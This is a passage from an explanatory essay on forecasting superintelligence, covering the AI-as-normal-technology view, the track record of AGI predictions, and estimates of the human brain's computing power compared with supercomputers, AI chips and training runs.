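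In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said many people had moved their dates later over the past year "as they realise how jagged AI performance is". This unevenness makes progress hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80 percent of fields may be very close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent requires. The problem is worse for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which has to be far ahead of the best humans in practically every field.

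The best reply is that AI companies have kept getting around limits of this kind. OpenAI's pretraining results, which Cotra and Denain analyzed, show no sign yet that the supply of text is holding models back. An AI that completes a week of software work presumably plans in some useful sense, whatever happens inside it. The results of 2026 have therefore considerably weakened the claims about planning and data. They have weakened the argument from unevenness much less, because most of the results come from mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer.

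### Slow effects: AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet. Both changed the world, but in the essay's view a technology affects the economy only as fast as people find uses for it, reorganize their work around it and learn to trust it.

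This is why they separate what AI can do from what people do with it. Electric motors are the standard example. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A hospital or a bank also has to deal with regulators, liability and old computer systems before it can hand work to AI, and a better model doesn't remove those obstacles.

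Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept for predicting the future. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have gained it mostly through tools and institutions, with little change in their brains. Since people will have AI tools too, they think AI should be compared with people who use those tools. They doubt that human limits leave enough room for AI to pull far ahead in most real tasks, the way it did in chess. For instance, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, especially people working in teams with simple software.

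Sarma and colleagues describe a benchmark that can test this prediction by comparing AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. A linear extrapolation of the trend had AI matching superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028. A large AI lead would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but a tie would not. The benchmark covers only questions with clear answers, and forecasting is a small part of good judgment.

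The RAND review divides AI progress into three stages. First, a system with a given ability exists, usually inside the company that made it. Later, people build it into products and everyday work. Later still, it affects employment, productivity or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

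Evidence from the first years of chatbots fits this picture fairly well. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but researchers in Denmark found hardly any effect on the labor market through early 2024. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities but did substantially worse on a task outside them. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools of 2026 are much better, so the 19 percent figure is a poor guide to their effect, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to be wary of staff estimates of how much AI helps.

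People who expect rapid change reply that AI, unlike electricity, could help people adopt it. A sufficiently capable AI could learn how an organization works, fix the old software and train the staff, so past delays may be a poor guide. How far this argument holds is hard to judge from today's systems, because it concerns much more capable ones.

Slow adoption of AI outside AI companies may not delay superintelligence much. Bostrom defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so a system could meet his definition inside one company while most hospitals still ran on old software. AI can speed up AI research if only a few AI companies adopt it quickly, and those companies know the tools best. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that at least one of them has adopted it quickly.

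Slow adoption could delay superintelligence by limiting investment. Sarma and colleagues put the largest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year. If customers take decades to change how they work, revenue may not grow fast enough to support such spending, and the growth of computing power would slow. Research may also meet obstacles, such as slow experiments, that more intelligence can't remove quickly.

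The central distinction between ability and use has held up through December 2026. Naam's comparison of test scores with real work supports it, even inside AI companies. The LEAP experts also take slow effects seriously. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be like that of electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor chose. But they also gave 24 percent to an impact like that of agriculture and 11 percent to one like the rise of humans, so they considered a much larger impact equally likely.

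### Reasons to distrust every date

The RAND review argues that AGI forecasting is an immature practice. Language models drafted most of the review's text, which researchers then checked and revised, but its main points rest on published work that others can examine.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are hard to assess because none has yet come true. A weather forecaster can look back over a thousand days given a "70 percent chance of rain" and count how many were wet, but nobody can do this for AGI. Skill at short-term questions, such as predicting next year's test scores, may not carry over to a vague event decades away. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists discussed the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially.

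Tests also quickly become less useful as models improve. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on MMLU, a 2020 exam covering 57 subjects, while human experts scored around 90 percent. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent, and later models have scored too high and too close together for the exam to distinguish between them. Some scores may be inflated because the questions leaked into the training data. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57 percent of the time.

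Many forecasters also have a stake in the answer. The companies that spend the most on AI often make the boldest predictions, so their spending is not independent evidence for their forecasts. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking, then released a substantially different version.

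Forecasts can also be hard to score when they leave their terms undefined. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* closes its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the report never defines AGI, so nobody will know how to score the prediction in a year's time. Benaich does publish his results, and of ten predictions for the previous year, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

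Forecasts can also change what they predict. Chip makers planned around Moore's law because they expected their rivals to keep up with it, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A widely believed forecast of AGI in 2027 could attract enough money to make it come true, or alarm governments into preventing it.

Sarma and colleagues consider the growth of computing power and the general movement of forecasts toward earlier dates to be robust signals, but they give predictions of specific years their lowest rating.

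### The record since 1958

Predictions of machine intelligence have failed for almost as long as the field has existed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects examples, including these:

| Made in | By | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | a computer will be world chess champion | 1968 |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon | machines will do any work a man can do | 1985 |
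| 1965 | I. J. Good | an ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | 2000 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | people will have substantially solved artificial intelligence | within a generation |
| 1970 | Marvin Minsky, as quoted at the time | a machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | computers with humanlike abilities | about 2010 |

Simon, Newell and Minsky all won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, so ignorance of the field doesn't explain their mistakes. The chess prediction came true in 1997, after 39 years instead of ten.

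Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, whose work the RAND review cites, studied 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. They found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. They also found that people tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they are asked. The surveys fit this pattern only in part. Researchers put it 45 years away in 2016 and 38 in 2022, well outside that range, but the 2023 and 2026 answers were both 24 years, which is within it.

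Recent predictions by well-known people have not done well either. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks. It marked one of the five as correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

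### What a record of failure proves

These lists can't show how often predictions fail. An archive of incorrect predictions leaves out the correct ones, and the Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Sarma and colleagues note that the optimism of the 1950s came mostly from a few prominent people, while others, such as Claude Shannon, were much more cautious.

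Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed must have failed. That would be true in 2026 whether it were going to arrive in 2028 or 2128, so even a complete list of failed predictions would not be enough to judge which is more likely. The failures do show that confidence and expertise were poor guides, which is a good reason to discount an argument that rests mainly on someone's authority.

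One can try to turn the record into a probability with Laplace's rule, treating attempts to build AI like tosses of a coin of unknown bias. After $n$ failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \frac{n+1}{n+k+1}.$$

If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which helped found the field, counts as one failed attempt, there have been 70 failures so far. With seven more attempts by the end of 2033, the formula gives a chance of $1 - 71/78$, or about 9 percent, by then. But perhaps a year in which computing resources barely grew should count for less than one in which they grew tenfold. If each tenfold increase in effective compute counts as an attempt instead, and there have been 25 so far with another coming every year, the chance by the end of 2033 is $1 - 26/33$, or about 21 percent.

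The same history supports both answers, and these numbers are only illustrations. Tom Davidson developed a much fuller version of this method in 2021. According to the RAND review, his central estimates ranged from the middle of the century to the 2030s, depending largely on what counts as an attempt and how fast research inputs grow. A long record of failure therefore justifies some caution, but not much confidence that the next decade's attempts will also fail.

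Recent forecasts have often erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that, before OpenAI announced o3, forecasters had predicted the best FrontierMath score for the end of 2025, and o3 beat their median prediction a year early by scoring 24 percent. OpenAI had access to the problems, which weakens this example, but it isn't the only one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

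If forecasts made in the 1960s gave dates that were too early and those made in 2025 gave dates that were too late, the failure of forecasts is weaker evidence that superintelligence will come later, and forecasters should widen their ranges in both directions. Someone who believes that nobody can date superintelligence has no more reason to rule out 2028 than to insist on it, and should distrust the panel's 2050 as much as the AI Futures Project's 2027.

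Accurate short-term forecasts also don't show who is right about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. People on both sides can expect similar test scores but disagree about what those scores will lead to, and next year's scores won't settle that disagreement.

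The complaint that forecasters have no track record is weaker as of 2026, because people can now check many forecasts of intermediate steps. But there are also new reasons to distrust forecasts, such as the large and rapid revisions by Lifland and colleagues.

### Who has changed their mind

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would arrive around 2050, and two years later moved the date to about 2040 because algorithms and computing power had improved faster than she expected. The median date for AGI among users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition is easier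 to meet than most. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but in October 2026 he wrote that even he had underestimated the pace.

Some forecasts have moved later. In late 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described AGI as "a decade away". Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, then moved it earlier again in response to the results of 2026.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been more consistent. He wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was hitting a wall. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), he accepted that companies were building agents to help with AI research, but seriously doubted that the agents would be great at it by the end of that year. He may have been right about that deadline, but less than a year after it, METR attributed most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI.

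Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect superintelligence to arrive late should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. If METR's recent trend continues, the best models' 50 percent time horizon will grow from about one week to two around March 2027. By Redwood Research's estimate, AI may already have passed this mark on software that is easy to check.

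## How much computing power matches a brain, and when machines had it

Bostrom's hardware forecast is one of the few parts of this debate that people can already check. Supercomputers reached his range for the human brain, $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second, about when he expected, and a single AI chip is now faster than the best-known later estimate for the brain. But no machine became as intelligent as a person when it reached that speed. Either brains do more computing than estimated, or the machines lacked something other than speed.

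### Four ways to estimate the brain's computing power

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do every mental task a human brain can do. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, and he consulted more than 30 experts.

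An amount of computing power that is enough to match a brain may be more than is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when there is only one existing bridge to look at. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

His mechanistic method, to which he gives the most weight, adds up the computing needed to reproduce the signals that pass between the brain's cells. Whatever happens inside a cell affects the task only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model can leave out the rest. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the numbers. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each neuron probably fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals per second. A simple model needs about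 one operation to work out the effect of a signal, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated:

$$(10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{15}) \times (1 \text{ to } 100) = 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

Working out when each neuron fires adds a similar amount of computation. Carlsmith thinks that learning probably fits within the same range, and that the brain's other signals, including some chemical ones, add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

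Bostrom had made the same kind of count, but assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse. With Carlsmith's firing rates, Bostrom's calculation gives $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ ops instead of $2.5 \times 10^{17}$. Most of the difference between their estimates comes from how often they assume neurons fire.

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Moravec used the retina, but Carlsmith points out that besides detecting edges and movement, it anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light, and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so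 estimates for the whole brain vary enormously.

Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex. A network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about $10^9$ operations to classify an image, and people can recognize about ten images a second, which makes $10^{10}$ FLOP/s. He assumed that a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much, or $10^{12}$ FLOP/s, and that classifying images takes 1 percent of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. The task then takes between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain, so the whole brain comes to $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his numbers for the two assumptions "very made-up", and other choices give anything from $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

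The limit method uses physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At body temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so the most it can erase is

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}.$$

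Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they calculate. If each operation erased only one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. It could perform about $10^{21}$ if each operation erased eight bits, and $10^{19}$ with today's multiplication circuits. This isn't a strict upper limit on the computing power needed to match a brain, because the brain may not work through operations of this kind, and in theory a machine can do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. But several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far below it.

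The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, measures this by how many links in a random network a computer can follow each second. If one signal across a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows $2 \times 10^{13}$ to $6 \times 10^{14}$ links per second. Eight top supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second, which suggests $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s for the brain. A rough estimate by Paul Christiano is lower. He calculated that the brain moves information no faster than a V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed up to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either calculation.

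| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | signals between cells | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| Functional | neural networks that predict the retina's output | $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ |
| Functional | image recognition in the visual cortex | $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Limit | energy needed to erase bits | at most $10^{19}$ to $7 \times 10^{21}$ |
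| Communication | comparison with a V100 chip | $10^{14}$ or less |
| Communication | links followed per second | $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ |

Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a brain, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that a computer needs more than $10^{21}$. Within the mechanistic range, he found the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch as an engineer might. He also warned that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures.

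### How much of the cell matters

Much higher estimates exist, mostly because their authors include more of what happens inside each cell. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to run a whole brain emulation, a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible, with the years in which they expected computers to be ready:

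| Level of detail | What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s | Supercomputer | Computer costing $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | when each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | $10^{18}$ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | also voltages and currents within each cell | $10^{22}$ | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | also the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | $10^{25}$ | 2044 | 2087 |

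All three rows describe the same brain, but the last figure is ten million times the first. Emulation is also harder than the task Carlsmith considered, because an emulation has to reproduce a particular brain, while his computer can use any method that achieves what brains can do. At the other extreme, the engineer Eric Drexler compared the computing power of narrow AI systems with that of the brain regions that perform similar tasks, and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is less than $10^{15}$ FLOP/s.

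The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in 2015 that matching the brain takes at least $10^{21}$ FLOP/s. His calculation concerns the dendrites, the branching fibers through which a neuron receives signals:

$$8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 200 \times 10{,}000 \times 5 \times 250 \times 5 \approx 10^{21}.$$

Dettmers's estimate assumes 86 billion neurons, each with 10,000 synapses and 250 dendritic branches, and a simulation that updates each neuron 200 times a second. It multiplies by five twice because the effects of a signal last for a while, so the simulation takes account of the five most recent updates for every synapse and again for every branch. Dettmers considered even this estimate too low, because it leaves out processes such as changes in which genes a neuron uses. He thought machines were unlikely to far surpass human intelligence this century, and later wrote that AGI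 would be physically impossible on ordinary computers.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, replied in 2021 that Dettmers's calculation multiplies numbers it should add. Multiplying 10,000 synapses by 250 branches implies a separate operation for every pair, but in most pairs the synapse is not on that branch. A program could instead calculate each synapse's effect, combine the effects on each branch, and pass on the totals. That takes about 10,250 operations per update instead of 2.5 million, or about 240 times fewer. The program could also keep a running record of each cell's state instead of going back over five past updates, which removes most of the factor of 25. Most synapses are silent at any given moment, which reduces the work by another factor of about ten. Byrnes put the total reduction at a factor of about 50,000, but he offered this as an argument against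 Dettmers's number, not as an estimate of his own.

The reply works well against the arithmetic but is less decisive about the processes that Dettmers left out, where Byrnes relied on analogies. One is that a full physical simulation of a transistor would be enormously complicated, but only a tiny part of that complexity helps a chip calculate. Another is that neuroscientists have struggled for generations to understand the neural circuits that produce rhythms, whereas a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. These analogies show that complicated biology can do a simple job, but they don't show how often this happens.

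Carlsmith mentions another way to arrive at $10^{21}$. Researchers trained a deep neural network to reproduce how a single neuron responds to its inputs, and using such a network for every neuron in the brain might take about that much computing power. The network may be a wasteful way to imitate a neuron, but nobody can yet rule out that neurons are that complicated. Scientists can't reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs while an animal goes about its life, so they can't check which simplified model is good enough.

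### When supercomputers reached the 1997 range

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how fast they solve a large system of equations. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate for the brain in June 2005, when it reached $1.37 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak of $1.25 \times 10^{17}$ in 2016, above the upper bound of $10^{17}$, but reached only $9.3 \times 10^{16}$ on the test, according to TOP500's *No.1 from June 2016 until November 2017*. IBM's Summit was the first machine to pass $10^{17}$ on the test, with a result of $1.22 \times 10^{17}$ that TOP500 (2018) announced in June.

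| Speed (FLOP/s) | When Bostrom's assumptions put it | First machine past it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ | 2004 to 2008 | Blue Gene/L | June 2005 |
| $10^{17}$ | 2014 to 2022 | Summit | June 2018 |
| $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ | 2015 to 2024 | Fugaku, at about $4 \times 10^{17}$ | 2020 |

This is a very good result for a forecast made two decades ahead, especially since Bostrom trusted Moore's law only until 2012. From December 1997 to June 2018, the speed of the fastest machine doubled about every 15 months, halfway between the 12 and 18 months he had used.

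Growth has since slowed. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), China's LineShine took first place in June 2026 and kept it in November at $2.198 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s. That is 18 times as fast as Summit, which implies a doubling time of about two years. The November list also had the fewest new machines of any TOP500 list. Sandberg and Bostrom's later forecast was slightly too early, since Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass $10^{18}$ FLOP/s on this test, did so in 2022 rather than 2019.

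Some people treated these speeds as a measure of intelligence. When Blue Gene/L reached $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second later in 2005, eWeek reported that it was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. The comparison fits Moravec's estimate, but Blue Gene/L could not hold a conversation or recognize a friend, because nobody had written a program that could do either.

### Why AI chips are hard to compare with supercomputers

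A supercomputer's ranking depends on how fast it calculates with 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions need this precision because small errors build up. Neural networks work well with much less precise numbers, often with only 16 or even 8 bits. These use less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process many more of them each second.

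The same machine can therefore have very different speeds at different precisions. The American supercomputer El Capitan scored $1.742 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second on the standard test and $1.67 \times 10^{19}$ on a version that does most of the work at lower precision, according to HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*. Chip makers now sometimes sacrifice high-precision speed for low-precision speed. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) notes that performance on 64-bit numbers fell when Nvidia replaced its Hopper chips with the Blackwell generation.

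Dividing an AI data center's speed by LineShine's would therefore exaggerate the data center's lead by a factor of ten or more. Low precision is probably fairer for comparisons with the brain. Bostrom assumed that a signal between neurons contains about 5 bits. If that is even roughly right, a 64-bit calculation is far more precise than anything a synapse does.

### One chip and one data center

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform $1.979 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. That is about twice the speed that Carlsmith considers probably enough to match a brain. About fifty of them would reach Bostrom's $10^{17}$.

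One H100 still has far too little memory, at 80 gigabytes, to store a brain's synapses. At one byte per synapse, $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses would take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 to 12,500 chips. Carlsmith assumed enough memory, but he mentions that memory limits have affected real simulations. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his simulated brain, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step. As with speed, the memory needed depends on how closely the software has to follow the brain, and a different kind of program might need less.

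The largest AI data centers have plenty of both. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expresses it as the number of H100 chips that would have the same speed. The largest it had observed was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 in May 2026. It projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July, which comes to

$$1.1 \times 10^{6} \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

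How many brains this amounts to depends entirely on the estimate:

| Estimate of what a brain needs | FLOP/s | H100 chips per brain | Brains that Colossus 2 could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, probably enough | $10^{15}$ | half of one | 2.2 million |
| Bostrom's upper figure of 1997 | $10^{17}$ | 50 | 22,000 |
| Emulation, spiking neurons | $10^{18}$ | 500 | 2,200 |
| Dettmers | $10^{21}$ | 500,000 | 2 |
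| Emulation, electrical detail | $10^{22}$ | 5 million | a fifth of one |
| Emulation, chemical detail | $10^{25}$ | 5 billion | about 1/4,600 of one |

These figures are based on each chip's top speed, which real programs rarely reach, and leave out the time that chips spend waiting for data. But even a 90 percent loss of speed would change whether Colossus 2 is fast enough for a brain only in Dettmers's row. In 1997 Bostrom allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get machines as fast as the best supercomputers. AI companies now own some of the largest computers in the world, and the record for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

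No machine yet reaches the two highest estimates. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and the largest planned for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have about $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. That is close to what an emulation with electrical detail needs. It would come five years earlier than Sandberg and Bostrom expected, though at a much lower numerical precision than they probably had in mind. An emulation with chemical detail would need more than a thousand times as much computing power.

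### Running a mind and training one

All these figures concern the speed at which a mind runs once it has been trained. Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognizes objects in photographs. It needs about $10^{10}$ operations to classify an image, but training it took about $10^{19}$, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program AlphaGo, played about five million games against itself during training. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

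People also have to learn, and one can estimate how much computation that takes. Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so a brain that performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s has by the age of thirty performed

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Without the "/s", FLOP means a total number of operations rather than a speed. A single H100 at full speed would take 16 years to perform this many operations, while Colossus 2 would take less than eight minutes.

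Companies now use much more than this to train a single AI model. The highest estimate from Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database, is about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That equals 940 human lifetimes of thirty years each. OpenAI has not published the figure, so the estimate may be far off. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI considers its best estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 31. Even a figure 31 times lower would equal 30 lifetimes.

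Other leading models took less computing power to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under $10^{26}$ FLOP each, and often much less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). This includes reinforcement learning after pretraining, according to backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), though another commenter there says the largest Claude models may have used more. So some of the most capable AI of 2026 took fewer than 100 lifetimes of brain computation to train.

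The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Extrapolating from GPT-6 Astra at that rate, I estimate that the largest training runs passed $10^{24}$ FLOP around the start of 2022. If a brain performs $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, it performs $10^{26}$ FLOP in a lifetime, a total the largest runs passed early in 2025. If it performs $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, the largest runs will not pass its lifetime total until about 2031. Machines therefore matched the brain much later in training computation than in running speed, and on the highest estimates they have not matched it in training yet.

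### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used this distinction as the basis for her 2020 forecast of when AI would be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. She used Carlsmith's work as a guide to how large a neural network would have to be, then estimated how much computation training it would take. She also projected how fast computing would become cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much companies would be willing to spend. From these estimates she calculated the probability, for each year, that someone could afford the training.

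She estimated the training requirement from quantities in biology, called biological anchors. One was the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, $10^{24}$ FLOP. Another was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she estimated at about $10^{41}$ FLOP. The lifetime figure may be too low, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. The evolution figure may be far too high, because natural selection is an undirected and wasteful way to search. The two figures differ by a factor of $10^{17}$, so neither gives a useful date alone.

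Cotra gave most weight to figures in between, which she derived from how neural networks learn. In simplified form,

$$C = F \times H \times D,$$

where $C$ is the total computation, $F$ is the speed at which the network runs, $D$ is the number of examples it needs, and $H$ is how many seconds of activity it takes to find out whether it did well on one example. Suppose $F$ is $10^{16}$ FLOP/s and the network needs $10^{14}$ examples. If it gets feedback every second, as it does when it predicts the next word, training takes $10^{30}$ FLOP. If it has to wait a day for each result, training takes nearly $10^{35}$. These numbers are illustrations, but they show why the forecast depended heavily on whether AI could learn long tasks from short ones.

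The result was roughly even odds by 2050. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent because it implied that companies could almost afford such AI in 2020, which seemed implausible. The largest training runs that year were already within a factor of about three of the anchor's $10^{24}$ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor has since proved more accurate than that weight suggests. Language models with broad abilities appeared within about a year of the first training runs of that size, and by 2026 AI was finishing software tasks that take a person a week. But the models of 2022 were a long way from transforming the economy, so a forecast based on the lifetime anchor alone would have put that transformation much too early. The longer anchors now look too pessimistic about what AI can learn to do in software and mathematics, since no training run has come near $10^{30}$ FLOP.

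### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected to the whole approach in the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He mainly argued that brains and AI systems use computing power so differently that knowing how much one needs hardly helps us estimate how much the other needs. He mocked the approach by pointing out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts.

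Yudkowsky also argued that AGI requires no fixed amount of computation, because the amount depends on what programmers know. With poor methods, they might need as much computation as all of evolution used, while with excellent methods a small computer might be enough. To predict a date, a forecaster therefore has to know which methods people will be using when they succeed, and those may not exist yet. Moravec's 1988 forecast of humanlike computers by about 2010 had gone wrong in this way, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think a more elaborate calculation would do better.

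Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report as a way to set rough limits. If training would be affordable by some year even with methods like today's, better methods could only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable use of the anchors, but it makes them much less informative. It also assumes that methods like today's would succeed with enough computation, which is disputed.

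The evidence since 2020 mostly supports Yudkowsky's point that the computation required changes as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues report a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of $3^6$, or about 700, in six years. A requirement of $10^{27}$ FLOP in 2020 would have fallen to about $10^{24}$ by 2026. Cotra's model included better algorithms but assumed slower progress, and nobody can infer the rate from biology.

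His analogy with the 20 watts is less convincing, because the problems a computer can solve clearly depend on how much computation it does, not on how much power it uses. AI has improved as companies have used more computation.

### What the wait after 2005 shows

The hardware for human-level AI has existed since 2005 if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, and since 2018 if Bostrom's upper figure was. One could conclude that AI had always lacked only the right ideas, not the hardware, as McCarthy believed.

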